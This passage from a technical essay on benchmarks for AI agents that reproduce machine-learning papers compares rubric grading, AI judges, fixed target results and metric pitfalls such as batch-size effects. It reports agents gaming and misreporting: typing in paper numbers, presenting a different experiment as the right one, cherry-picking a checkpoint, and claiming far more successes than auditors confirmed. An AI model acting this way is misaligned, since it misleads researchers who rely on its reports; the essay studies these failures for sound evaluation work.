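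It becomes a weaker reason as agents get better. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026), a study from another field, suggests how far rubric credit and correct answers can diverge. It graded 770 agent runs both by rubric and by an automatic check of the final answer. The rubric gave some credit to 94.2% of the runs, but only 34.2% of the top tenth by rubric score passed the automatic check. In the middle of the range, runs with higher rubric scores weren't consistently more likely to pass. A very high rubric score was therefore a useful sign, but a difference of a few points between two agents meant little. Biology rubrics may behave differently from PaperBench's, which paper authors helped write.

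*PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a benchmark that covers several scientific disciplines, reports each agent's average partial score and the number of tasks on which it scores above 0.9. The submission in the worked example would count as 0.528 in the average but would not count as complete. Fixing the resizing would raise its score only to 0.75 if the accuracy was still wrong. However, if the main result carries less than a tenth of a rubric's weight, an agent could miss it and still pass the 0.9 cut-off. Reporting the result leaves separately, as Starace and colleagues do in an appendix, avoids this problem.

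One advantage of partial credit in PaperBench is that each leaf of the rubric is a yes-or-no decision, which AI judges seem to handle better than finer grades. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) tested judges on reports written by AI research tools. The judges' F1 agreement with people was between 0.72 and 0.76 when they could only pass or fail a requirement, and about 20 points lower when they could also award a middle grade.

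### Rubrics written by language models

Two engineers drafted the PaperBench rubric for each paper, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's authors corrected it. Each rubric took many tens of hours spread over several weeks. At that rate, a benchmark of thousands of papers is not feasible.

Coarser rubrics would take less work to write, but they can change the score drastically. Starace and colleagues merged rubric leaves for one submission and had the same judge grade it at each level of detail. The judge gave it 25% with all 361 leaves, 30% with 30 larger requirements (at a tenth of the grading cost), and 93% when it graded the whole submission as a single requirement. Since the submission and the judge stayed the same, most of the apparent strictness came from the rubric.

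The alternative is to let a language model write the rubrics. Starace and colleagues found in 2025 that models such as o1 couldn't do this reliably. *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?* (Hong, Li et al., 2026) compared generated rubrics with human-written ones for paper reproduction. Scores from its best method agreed with those from the human rubrics almost as well as a human baseline did. But the generated rubrics were often too fine-grained and tended to give high scores.

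Generated rubrics also make scores harder to compare. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based grading, rubrics from one model are consistent with each other but differ considerably from another model's. Two teams that generate rubrics with different models may therefore be using different benchmarks, even if their agents reproduce the same papers.

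Replica, from August 2026, is the largest attempt so far to use such rubrics for paper reproduction. Falck, Sabri and colleagues built it mainly to train agents (*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, 2026). It has 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers published between 1990 and 2026. In each task, the agent receives a paper with one figure removed and has one hour to reproduce the figure by running experiments on a seventh of an H200 GPU. If the original experiment is too large, the agent should run the most faithful smaller version it can.

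Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure, so that the rubric focuses on the scientific claim rather than exact values. GPT-5.5, working as a coding agent, then judges the submission. It has ten minutes to inspect it, can rerun the code, and sees the original figure. It scores the submission from 0 to 1 on each of five criteria: the look of the figure, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness to the method, use of the available computing power, and honesty. The overall score is the average of the five.

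This is much cheaper than PaperBench's procedure, but there is little evidence that the judge is right. Falck and colleagues asked experts to rank six attempts at each of ten tasks and measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The judge and the experts ordered about 60% of pairs the same way (τ = 0.19), compared with 50% expected from guessing. Two experts agreed on about 65% (τ = 0.30). Repeated rankings by the judge agreed on about 83% (τ = 0.66), which shows that it is fairly consistent but not that it is correct.

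Agreement was low partly because Falck and colleagues chose hard cases, tasks on which their rubric judge disagreed strongly with a simpler judge that used the same instructions for every paper. When the two judges ranked a pair differently, the experts agreed with the rubric judge 63% of the time. With so few tasks, this could still be due to chance (p = 0.109).

### Faraday, an agent trained on such scores

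Falck and colleagues used 242 of the tasks to train an agent called Faraday. It is a fairly small language model, Qwen3.6-27B, that plans the experiments and uses GPT-5.5 to write the code. The judge's scores served as the reward during training, so the model became more likely to repeat whatever had scored well.

Faraday then outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex on 73% of the training tasks. On the 68 test tasks, which come from papers applying AI to other sciences, it beat both on 60%. The test figure is better evidence because Faraday had been trained on the training tasks and the other agents had not.

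But the judge that gave these scores was also used to train Faraday. Some of Faraday's lead could come from having learned to produce work that this judge scores highly, even though Faraday never saw the rubrics. To check, Falck and colleagues had experts rank the three agents in cases where the judge put Faraday well ahead. The experts ranked Faraday above both of the others in 29 of 41 rankings. This makes it unlikely that the large leads the judge gave Faraday are merely artefacts of training. As Falck and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that experts would prefer Faraday on average, because the study excluded cases where the judge gave Faraday a small lead or none.

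Checking by hand, Falck and colleagues found some differences that comparing figures alone would miss. One task was to show that a small neural network could learn to produce regular pulses. Training failed at first for both Faraday and the GPT-5.5 agent. Faraday's coding tool tried to set the network's weights by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found settings that made training work. The GPT-5.5 agent used extra training signals to steer the network towards the desired behaviour, then picked a checkpoint that happened to show it. Both produced a figure, but only Faraday's came from a fair test of the claim. Falck and colleagues chose this example from tasks where Faraday had an especially large lead, so it isn't typical.

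Faraday was not tested on PaperBench. Its Replica scores can't substitute for PaperBench scores, because a small, faithful experiment can score well on Replica without matching any of the numbers reported in the original paper.

### When the judge or the rubric changes

Starace and colleagues expected judges to improve, making PaperBench scores more reliable. Better judges would measure new agents more accurately, but the new scores would be harder to compare with older ones. If a stricter judge gave a new agent 30%, nobody could say how much it had improved on Claude's 21.0% without regrading the old submissions.

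The simplest remedy is to use the same judge every time. Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of AI tests, includes an unfinished version of PaperBench whose documentation has instructions to grade all agents with the same judge model. The specified judge is the version of o3-mini used in the original tests, dated January 31, 2025. This keeps scores comparable but also preserves the old judge's errors, and it works only while OpenAI still offers that model. Even then, o3-mini can grade the same submission differently on a second run.

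If the old model is being retired, a team can test its replacement on JudgeEval. A similar F1 score would be some evidence that the two judges grade alike, but not enough, because one could err by being too lenient and the other by being too harsh. Regrading a sample of old submissions with both judges would show any such difference directly.

Rubrics can change as well. In RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues use one general rubric for every paper, which they froze on July 16, 2026. Any later change requires a new version number and regrading the affected runs. This rule is easy to follow with one rubric, but PaperBench has 20, and correcting a single leaf in any of them would strictly require regrading every agent's work on that paper.

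### Papers the model has already seen

The blacklist keeps agents from opening the authors' code, but a model may have seen that code in training. Starace and colleagues acknowledged that such contamination could inflate scores, but thought it unlikely to affect the models of early 2025 because the papers were so recent. That reason no longer applies to newer models. The training data of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, for example, runs to about the end of 2025, well over a year after the conference.

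Their other reply is stronger. The original code is often incomplete or faulty and has no reproduce.sh script, so even a model that had memorized it perfectly wouldn't earn full marks. But the model could earn many of the code leaves, so Code-Dev, which grades only those, is the variant most vulnerable to memorization. OpenAI also keeps some papers private, and a model that did much worse on those than on the public ones would be suspect.

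Falck and colleagues are less worried about contamination in Replica. They argue that models have surely seen some of the papers and figures, but not the working process behind them, because nobody recorded it. This is true, but an agent that knows what a figure should look like can still tell when its experiment has gone wrong. In their tests, every agent scored lower on more recent papers. They suggest two reasons, which the data can't separate: models have read less about recent papers, and recent experiments need more computing power.

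One way to make an agent's memory of a paper less useful is to alter the paper. Falck and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write 20 modified tasks, and the judge preferred Faraday to the GPT-5.5 agent on 19 of them. Half of the tasks keep the paper's claim but use different data, which is a sensible test. The other half change the claim, usually to its opposite. In one, the altered paper says that a correction step in a popular training method makes no difference, although the original found that omitting it can make training unstable. If the original finding is right, an experiment run honestly should contradict the altered paper, and an agent that matches the altered figure has probably done something wrong. Falck and colleagues caution that they never checked their judge against human judgments on these tasks.

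## Scoring against a fixed target result

A rubric gives an agent credit for parts of the work. The alternative is to choose one number from each paper before any agent runs, along with how close the agent must come to it and how much computing power it may use. A score of 30% then means the agent reproduced 30% of the chosen results, which is much easier to interpret than 30% on PaperBench. But the score depends heavily on which numbers and tolerances are chosen.

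The main example is RECLAIM, which Salunkhe and colleagues released in September 2026. Its 100 papers come from the NeurIPS 2025 conference.

### Choosing the number

For each paper, Salunkhe and colleagues recorded a "match target" consisting of the metric, its value in the paper, the model or data the value applies to, the configuration that produced it, and the kind of comparison that decides success. They chose the configuration that needed the least compute while supporting the paper's central claim. Papers usually emphasize results from their largest model, so an agent that reaches the target may have confirmed the claim only at a small scale.

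One of the papers introduces SharpZO, a method for adapting an image-text model to a new task. The method only runs the model forwards, without the usual backward calculation of how each adjustment would change the error. The target to match is 79.42% accuracy on the test set of EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images in ten classes. The configuration specifies the standard CLIP ViT-B/16 model and 16 training images per class.

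According to the SharpZO paper, this experiment took 12.7 minutes on an A100 GPU. Salunkhe and colleagues count an A100 as 0.32 of the faster H100, so they estimate the cost at

0.2117 hours × 0.32 ≈ 0.07 H100-hours.

Each paper gets a budget of 8, 32 or 96 H100-hours, depending on how much compute its experiment is estimated to need. SharpZO gets 8 H100-hours, over a hundred times its estimate. Most estimates are rougher than SharpZO's, because only 20 of the 100 could be taken directly from the papers.

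The agent receives the paper, links to any released artifacts, and the target result, but not the configuration that produced it. It therefore has to work out which experiment gave 79.42%.

RECLAIM has three tiers, based on what each paper's authors released. Papers in the Run tier have code, data and weights. Retrain papers lack weights, so the agent has to train the model. Reimplement papers have no code. Salunkhe and colleagues checked that the released files were available but, unlike the builders of CORE-Bench, kept papers whose code had bugs.

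### How close is close enough

If the paper states a tolerance, RECLAIM uses it. Otherwise, RECLAIM allows the same 5% relative tolerance as AutoExperiment, but applies it to the published number instead of the output of working code. For SharpZO, any accuracy from 75.4% to 83.4% passes.

A "reproduced" verdict can mean quite different things for different papers, because the 100 targets don't all require the same kind of result. Only 62 require a number close to the paper's. Another 21 require the method to beat a baseline by any margin, so 41% against a baseline of 40% is a success even if the paper claimed a much larger improvement. Fourteen set a threshold the result must reach. Of the remaining three, one requires a result within a range, one requires an improvement of a certain size, and one has no stated type.

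Even among the 62, the 5% rule is much stricter for some metrics than for others. One target is a test accuracy of 97.3%. An agent could pass with 92.5%, although its model would make nearly three times as many errors as the original. If the paper had instead reported an error rate of 2.7%, the agent would have needed one between 2.57% and 2.83%.

A tolerance can also be wider than the effect the paper reports. LayerNorm Scaling is a small change to the design of language models. In the paper, it lowers a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from 26.73 to 25.76. RECLAIM's target is 25.76, and a 5% tolerance either way gives a range from 24.47 to 27.05, which includes the 26.73 measured without the change.

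DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the agents tested, found that the released code never switched the change on, because the capitalization of an option's name didn't match. It fixed the bug and trained the model both ways. The perplexity was 24.93 with the change and 25.07 without it, so the improvement shrank from 0.97 to 0.14. The attempt still counts as a success. An agent that never noticed the bug could also have passed, by training the old design and getting about 25.07. If the target had been to beat the baseline, that agent would have had two nearly identical numbers and a good reason to look for the cause.

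### Checking how the agent got the number

Salunkhe and colleagues use Claude Sonnet 5 to audit every attempt. The auditor reads the logs and output files and treats the agent's report as unproven. It can recompute a metric from saved predictions, but it doesn't rerun the experiment. It then scores the attempt from 0 to 10.

| Score | Verdict | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Reproduced | Right experiment, target reached, and random variation controlled |
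| 9 | Reproduced | The same, but with a single uncontrolled run |
| 8 | Reproduced | Target reached, with minor deviations |
| 7 | Partial | Just outside the tolerance, or inside it with an unresolved deviation |
| 6 | Partial | Right quantity, but a clear miss |
| 5 | Not reproduced | The authors released no evaluation code, and the agent's careful reconstruction gave a different result |
| 4 | Not reproduced | A seriously flawed attempt, such as an unchecked reimplementation |
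| 3 | Not reproduced | Resources ran out during the right experiment |
| 2 | Not reproduced | Early failure, or the wrong task |
| 1 | Unverifiable | No real attempt, honestly reported |
| 0 | Disqualified | A misleading report or a number with a false origin |

The auditor marks each violation as low, medium or high in severity, and a program sets the score to 0 if any is high. High-severity violations include typing the paper's number into the code, presenting a different experiment as the right one, and copying a result from a file that the paper's authors released and passing it off as new. An agent that openly says it used such a file can score at most 4, because the file would contain the same number even if the paper was wrong. Fifty-three attempts had a high-severity violation.

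One of these concerned a method for compressing image classifiers, with a target accuracy of 79.01%. Muse Spark 1.2, a model from Meta, implemented the paper's update rule as printed, but accuracy stayed near 12%. The agent then switched to a standard training method, reached 89.26%, and reported a successful reproduction. The auditor gave it 0 because it had in effect tested the older method that the paper argues against.

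Qwen3.6-27B made a subtler mistake on a paper about planning short routes. The target, with a certain option turned off, was a result 3.25% worse than the best known route. A bug kept the option on, so the agent measured 2.86%, exactly the figure in the paper's table for that setting. The attempt scored 6, but 2.86% is within the 15% tolerance of the target, so only the auditor's check of the method could have stopped it from passing.

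The auditor can also be too harsh. On an object-detection paper, DeepSeek-V4-Flash tested the released weights and got the target of 46.3% exactly. It scored only 4 because the match target describes a full training run. But the agent never saw the configuration, and the paper is in the Run tier, where testing released weights is supposed to be enough.

Three people checked the auditor by grading the 396 attempts that started, one person per attempt, without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor's F1 for the "reproduced" verdict was 0.82. PaperBench's judge has a similar F1 of 0.83, but that figure is for individual requirements in a rubric.

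For two graders, F1 is

2 × (attempts both passed) / (auditor's passes + humans' passes).

The auditor passed 73 attempts. If the people also passed 73, about 60 attempts were passed by both. But an F1 of 0.82 is possible with anywhere from about 51 to 105 human passes, so it doesn't show whether the auditor is too strict or too lenient overall. Only one person judged each attempt, so it's also unclear how often people would have agreed with each other.

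The agents' own verdicts were much less reliable. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes, but the auditor confirmed success in 10 of its attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported its successes, claiming 19 when the auditor confirmed 27.

### What four agents reproduced

All four agents used the same plain harness and attempted each paper once.

| RECLAIM, September 2026 | Run | Retrain | Reimplement | All papers |
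|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 (41%) | 9 of 33 (27%) | 4 of 33 (12%) | 27% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9 of 34 (26%) | 9 of 33 (27%) | 5 of 33 (15%) | 23% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 of 34 (15%) | 6 of 33 (18%) | 2 of 33 (6%) | 13% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 of 34 (9%) | 5 of 33 (15%) | 2 of 33 (6%) | 10% |

Across all four agents, the rates in the three tiers, ordered from most material provided to least, are 23%, 22% and 10%. Missing code seems to make a paper much harder to reproduce, while missing weights may make little difference. The best rates in each tier fall more steadily, from 41% to 27% to 15%, but only DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better on Run papers than on Retrain papers.

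However, the tiers contain different papers, so they isolate the effect of missing code less well than CORE-Bench's levels do. Reimplement papers also need bigger experiments, averaging an estimated 19 H100-hours compared with 4 for Run papers. Eight Reimplement papers and no Run papers have the 96-hour budget, and only one of 48 attempts with that budget succeeded. Without the 96-hour papers, the success rate is still only 12% or 13% for Reimplement, compared with 23% for Run. So experiment size explains at most a small part of the gap.

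Salunkhe and colleagues left out all Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost, so none of these rates measures what the best agents can do. Small differences between the rates could easily be due to chance, because there was only one attempt per paper. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 41% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, and the best two Reimplement scores differ by a single paper.

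### Unused budgets and near misses

Failed attempts used on average only 29% of their computing budget. This suggests that agents gave up early, but some of the unused time was unnecessary. By the benchmark's estimates, running all 100 experiments once would take 1,154 H100-hours, or 45% of the 2,552 available to each agent.

The agents stopped early on the largest experiments. The estimates for the 96-hour papers total 56% of their budgets, but the agents used only 6%, so most of these attempts can't have included the full experiment.

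The most common mistake was to write the method from scratch and never check any part of it against the paper. This was the main problem in 63 of the 400 attempts, and more time would not have helped. In one attempt, MiniMax-M2.7 was working on a method for image datasets in which some categories have few examples. The paper reports 61.4% accuracy for a simple baseline and 65.9% for the new method. The agent's baseline reached only 54.2%, a clear sign of an error in its code. The agent kept building on that code and ended at 40.8%.

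Another 76 attempts ran a faithful version of the experiment but got a number outside the tolerance. Counting them all as successes would raise the overall success rate from 18% to 37%. No person has tried these experiments on the same machines, so Salunkhe and colleagues can't separate the agents' errors from random variation, differences in hardware or mistakes in the papers.

MiniMax-M2.7's attempt at SemCoT, a method for shortening a language model's reasoning, shows the difficulty. The target is about 46% on a set of arithmetic problems, so the 5% rule allows 43.7% to 48.3%. The agent tested the model on the 200 problems in the released file (the paper mentions 300) and got 39%. On 200 randomly chosen problems, the standard error of a 46% score is

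√(0.46 × 0.54 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points.

A model with a true accuracy of 46% would thus score outside the tolerance about half the time. A score as low as 39% would be unusual but possible. The agent could have learned more by repeating the experiment, which it expected to take 2.1 H100-hours. It decided against this to save its budget, although it had 31 hours left.

### Averaging the distance from the target

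*ReproduceBench* measures how far an agent's result is from a reference result, so its scores distinguish near misses from large ones, unlike a pass mark. Zhao, Sang and colleagues (2026) introduced this benchmark of 13 papers in *AUTOREPRODUCE*, together with AutoReproduce, a harness that also searches the papers and code that a paper cites for details that the paper leaves out.

Their "performance gap" is the average over all papers of

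|R − A| / max(R, A),

where R is the reference result and A is the agent's. If the reference is 79.4% and the agent gets 76.8%, the gap is 2.6 / 79.4 ≈ 3.3%. Dividing by the larger number keeps the gap from exceeding 100%. If the agent's code doesn't run, A is 0 and the gap is 100%.

The reference results come from the papers' official code, which Zhao and colleagues cleaned up and ran themselves. So, as in CORE-Bench, a match doesn't confirm the number printed in the paper.

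The average gap mixes two things: how often the code runs and how good the results are when it does. If a share r of the attempts run and their average gap is g, the total is

(1 − r) + r × g.

Solving this for g gives the last column below. The other figures are averages over three attempts per paper by models that are long out of date.

| Harness and model | Attempts that ran | Performance gap | Gap when the code ran |
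|---|---|---|---|
| AutoReproduce, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9% | 19.7% | 15% |
| AutoReproduce, o3-mini | 92.3% | 24.3% | 18% |
| AutoReproduce, GPT-4o | 76.9% | 41.8% | 24% |
| Agent Laboratory, GPT-4o | 23.1% | 82.3% | 23% |
| PaperCoder, o3-mini | 17.9% | 89.2% | 40% |

With GPT-4o, AutoReproduce had half the gap of Agent Laboratory, an older harness. But when the code ran, their results were about equally far from the reference. AutoReproduce's whole advantage came from producing code that ran more often. (Agent Laboratory's few working attempts may have been on easier papers, in which case this comparison flatters it.)

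An agent can also get a small gap with the wrong method, because new methods often improve on old ones by only a few per cent. In the LayerNorm Scaling paper, the old design's perplexity is 26.73 and the new one's is 25.76. An agent that trained the old design would have a gap of 0.97 / 26.73 ≈ 3.6%, far smaller than any average in the table.

Zhao and colleagues use OpenAI's o1 to score how well an agent's code matches the paper's method. The score depends heavily on what o1 compares the code with. AutoReproduce with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.6 against key points from the paper, 60.3 against the reference code, and 77.6 against both together. Scores based on both agreed best with human graders.

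The judge's score can't replace running the code, though. In one test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, removing the steps in which AutoReproduce debugs and refines its code lowered the combined score only from 70.0 to 68.3, while the performance gap rose from 31.6% to 88.8%. Most of the code probably no longer ran, but the judge still rated it almost as faithful as before.

### Letting the agent set the target

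Fixing the target in advance also prevents an agent from choosing an easy one. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) let the agent list the results to reproduce and set its own rule for accepting each. They ran it three times on each of four papers, and it matched all 158 of its targets.

A run counted as complete only when every target matched, and the agent received up to ten follow-up prompts to keep going until then, so a 100% completion rate here is not a 100% success rate in RECLAIM's sense. Each matching rule had to be set before the agent judged the result, which prevents some cheating, but runs on the same paper still differed in their targets and rules. Hans and Bilionis therefore had to set fixed thresholds themselves to compare accuracy across runs.

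### A public contest with points for every claim

The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge specified the claims to test but set no fixed tolerance for how closely a reproduced result had to match the paper's. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, organized it with alphaXiv, a website for discussing papers. Participants used agents to test claims from papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and published a "logbook" of each attempt.

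Hugging Face's instructions for agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, require a page of evidence for each claim but set no numerical tolerance. They also let an agent replace a paper's language model with a similar open one if the original model wasn't the paper's own contribution. This made more papers testable, but an agent using a different model can't be expected to get the same number as the paper.

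*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid, August 2026) reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers in 19 days. An AI judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and counted 266 (12%) as fully reproduced. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

A reply to a post by ProCreations, who finished second, describes one such conflict. A theoretical paper makes a claim about a setting α that can go up to 2/3. ProCreations tested α = 2/3 in 60 variants and found that the claim failed. Another participant mainly tested values from 0.1 to 0.5, dismissed a miss near the upper limit as slow convergence, and reported that the claim held. The judge accepted both logbooks because each contained evidence for its conclusion. A match target with α = 2/3 in its configuration would have made both participants test that value.

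Both logbooks also earned full points for the claim. Hugging Face (2026) awarded two points for fully reproducing or fully refuting a claim, one for a small-scale "toy" reproduction, and none otherwise. It ranked participants by total points across all papers, so someone who tested one paper perfectly would finish far below someone who tested hundreds fairly well.

The winner submitted 363 judged logbooks, about 19 for each day of the contest, and earned 3,863 of a possible 3,882 points. ProCreations earned 3,805 of 3,884 with 352 logbooks. Both had almost the same number of claims, so the 58-point gap came from claims that were inconclusive or tested only at a small scale. But competing for first place took hundreds of papers. The effect of volume is clearest for the account abidlabs, which fell from 94th to 231st when the leaderboard counted only one of its logbooks.

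Hugging Face called the points a starting point for awards and had people check the winners' results. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, the organizers also rechecked every claimed refutation.

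## Which evaluation settings and validation batch rules must be fixed

A fixed target result gives an agent a number to reach but doesn't specify how to measure it. Some evaluation settings shift a result by a fraction of a point, others by seventy points. Validation batch size makes almost no difference in correct code, but several common mistakes make the score depend on it.

### Settings that change the score

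*CTSCAN* (Ivchenko, 2026) measured how much the data split can affect a score. The task is to mark diseased areas in chest scans, each made up of many image slices. Shuffling all the slices before dividing them puts slices of the same patient into both the training set and the test set. With this split, all 89 test cases also appeared in training, and the network scored 0.67 on Dice, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the marked areas overlap with the true ones. When each patient's slices were kept together, the same network, trained the same way, scored 0.21.

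The second test set has only ten cases, so 0.21 is a rough figure, but another network fell by a similar amount, from 0.71 to 0.25. If a paper had mixed its slices, an agent that split the data properly would do better science but miss the paper's number by a wide margin. A benchmark therefore has to publish the list of examples in each part of the split, as Ivchenko does, and not just the proportions. The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in training a small language model quickly, likewise fixes the validation data for every entrant.

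Preprocessing, such as the cropping and resizing of photographs, must also match. For language models, the context length must match too. This is how much preceding text the model can use when it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). If the code cuts a 4,096-token document into pieces of 512, the model starts without context eight times instead of once, and its average loss will usually be higher.

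Researchers should set a rule in advance for choosing the checkpoint, such as "the last one" or "the best on the validation set". They should also say what their random seeds controlled. A seed is the starting number for a program's random choices, and an average over "three seeds" may cover different starting weights, different choices of test examples, or both.

Tests of models that control a robot or game character usually limit the number of steps. galilai-group, which publishes a software library for such models, tests DINO-WM with a limit of 50 steps, although the original paper had no limit. The two success rates measure different things even if everything else is the same.

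### When the batch size is a free choice

For each example i in a test set of N, the evaluation code records one or more numbers aᵢ, such as the loss or whether the answer was correct. It then computes

score = g(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N),

where g turns the totals into the metric. For accuracy, g divides the number of correct answers by N. A sum is the same however the code groups its terms, so the batch size can't affect the score. A team can choose whatever size fits its GPU's memory and runs fastest, and a benchmark has no reason to fix it.

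This holds only if aᵢ depends on example i and not on its neighbours in the batch, if every example enters the sum exactly once, and if the code applies g once, at the end. When any of these fails, the batch size becomes part of what the code measures. (The training batch size is never free in this sense, since it changes the model itself.)

### Uneven batches

Suppose a test set has 1,010 examples and the code processes them in batches of 100. The first ten batches have a mean loss of 1.00, and the last batch, with only ten examples, has a mean loss of 2.00. The mean over all examples is

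(1,000 × 1.00 + 10 × 2.00) / 1,010 = 1.010.

A common shortcut is to average the batch means instead, which gives

(10 × 1.00 + 2.00) / 11 = 1.091.

Here each example in the last batch counts ten times as much as any other. Some code drops an incomplete last batch, which makes the result 1.000. Dropping it is sensible in training, and researchers often carry the habit over into evaluation.

All three numbers come from the same model and the same data. With a batch size of 101, the data would divide into ten equal batches, and every method would give 1.010. A team could therefore lower its reported loss from 1.091 to 1.010 just by changing the batch size from 100 to 101.

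Dropping examples also changes the test set. The invented classifier has 5,000 test photographs, so a batch size of 256 would drop 136 of them and 512 would drop 392. If the files are sorted by category, the dropped photographs may all come from a single category.

The opposite error is common when several GPUs share the work. The software may repeat a few examples to give each GPU the same number. With eight GPUs, a test of 30 problems becomes a test of 32 because two are counted twice. A model that solves 15 of the 30 should score 50.0%, but if those 15 include both repeated problems, its score rises to 17 of 32, or 53.1%. The code has to remove the duplicates before it computes the score.

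### Perplexity, F1 and overlap

Equal batches don't help when the metric isn't a plain average. Perplexity is e raised to the mean loss per token. Suppose two batches with the same number of tokens have losses of 2 and 4. The pooled loss is 3, so the perplexity is

e³ ≈ 20.1.

Computing a perplexity for each batch and averaging the two gives

(e² + e⁴) / 2 ≈ 31.0.

When batches are the same size, the average of their perplexities is never lower than the correct value, and the error grows as their losses move further apart. For two batches with losses of 2.9 and 3.1, the error is only 0.5%. Smaller batches tend to differ more from each other, so this mistake makes a model look worse at small batch sizes.

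F1, the measure of agreement between AI judges and people in PaperBench and RECLAIM, has the same problem. For a model that looks for tumours in scans, it is

2 × correct finds / (2 × correct finds + false alarms + misses).

| | Correct finds | False alarms | Misses | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch A | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Batch B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Both batches pooled | 10 | 2 | 4 | 0.77 |

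The average of the two batch scores is 0.62, well below the pooled score of 0.77. Adding a batch with nothing to find and no false alarms would not change the pooled score, but that batch's own F1 would be 0/0. Some code sets this to 0, which lowers the average over the three batches to 0.41, and some sets it to 1, which raises the average to 0.74.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a marked area matches the true one. It is the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in either. If these counts are 900 and 1,000 for one image and 10 and 100 for another, the pooled IoU is 910 / 1,100 ≈ 0.83, while the average of the two images' IoUs is 0.50. Both metrics are reasonable, but pooling gives more weight to large objects, while averaging by image weights all images equally. Pooling within each batch and then averaging over batches gives a third metric, which depends on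 the batch size.

"Mean IoU" usually means an average over classes, such as road, car and pedestrian. The usual procedure is to add up the pixels for each class over the whole test set, compute one IoU per class, and average these.

The evaluation also needs a rule for classes that are missing from part of the data. Ivchenko's 0.67 is the average Dice over three disease classes, but when the same results are split by data source, each of the three sources scores between 0.25 and 0.42. The largest source, PleThora, scores 0.249, almost exactly a third of the 0.744 for the class "pleural effusion". This is probably because PleThora has labels only for that class and the code counts the other two as zeros. If so, the PleThora score reflects this convention more than the network's performance.

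### Texts of different lengths

A GPU processes a batch of texts as a rectangular table, so the software fills the shorter texts up with padding, meaningless tokens that the model should ignore. Suppose a batch has one text of 50 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0 and one of 10 tokens with a mean loss of 4.0. The total losses are 100 and 40, so the average per token is

(100 + 40) / 60 ≈ 2.33,

while the average per text is (2.0 + 4.0) / 2 = 3.0. A paper may use either, and an agent that picks the other one will miss the target even with a perfect copy of the model.

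The short text needs 40 padding tokens. If the code wrongly includes these in the average, and the model predicts them with almost no loss, the average loss is 140 / 100 = 1.40. This number varies by batch because the longest text in the batch determines the amount of padding. With one text per batch, there would be no padding and so no error.

Padding can also distort the model's calculations if the code fails to hide it from the real tokens or numbers their positions wrongly. A text's loss would then depend on the other texts in its batch. Running a few short texts alone and then with a long one tests for this, because their losses should stay the same apart from rounding.

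A per-token average must weight each batch by its token count, even without padding. Two batches of 16 texts each may contain 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, so weighting their averages equally repeats the uneven-batch mistake.

### Losses that compare examples with each other

Some metrics depend on the batch by design. A contrastive loss, often used to train models that link images with captions, measures whether the model can pick the right caption for an image from all the captions in the batch. The other captions are the "in-batch negatives". For a batch of B pairs, a model that guesses gives the right caption a probability of 1/B, so its loss is

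−ln(1/B) = ln B.

Random guessing gives a contrastive loss equal to the natural log of the batch size, which is 3.47 for a batch of 32 and 5.55 for a batch of 256. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a probability of about 5% for the right caption, which is about 1.6 times chance among 32 captions and more than twelve times chance among 256. A paper that reports a contrastive validation loss without the batch size therefore hasn't given a usable target.

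The loss also depends on which examples are in the batch. A dog photograph's caption is harder to pick out from 31 other captions about dogs than from captions about ships and bridges, so data sorted by topic gives a higher loss than shuffled data.

A benchmark can still let teams choose the batch size for the computation. The model can process the images and captions in batches of any size and store the results, and the code can then compute the loss over fixed groups of, say, 256 pairs from a published list. No groups are needed if the model has to pick each image's caption from the entire test set, but that is a different and harder test.

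### Rounding errors

Even correct code can give slightly different numbers at different batch sizes, because a GPU may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, and rounding can make the order affect the total. For example, with three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each sum rounds back to 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01.

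For the photograph classifier, this would matter only when two categories are almost tied. A language model that writes long answers is more sensitive, because one changed token alters the context for every token after it. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) ran a small language model on the same texts alone and in batches of 32. With BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, the model's top choice changed at 320 of 32,640 positions. It changed at 45 positions with FP16, a more precise 16-bit format, and at none with the 32-bit format FP32. Running the texts alone twice gave identical results, so the batching caused the changes.

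The effect also depended on the length of the text. At 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the model's scores at about 54% of positions, while a batch of 32 changed none. At 512 tokens, none of the three batch sizes changed the scores, so a team that tested only texts of that length could easily miss the effect.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how benchmark scores vary with batch size and hardware. They tested four models in 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes, and always took the model's most probable token. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation across the setups of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was about one point. These figures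 combine the effects of batch size and hardware, but a team reproducing a paper often has to change both.

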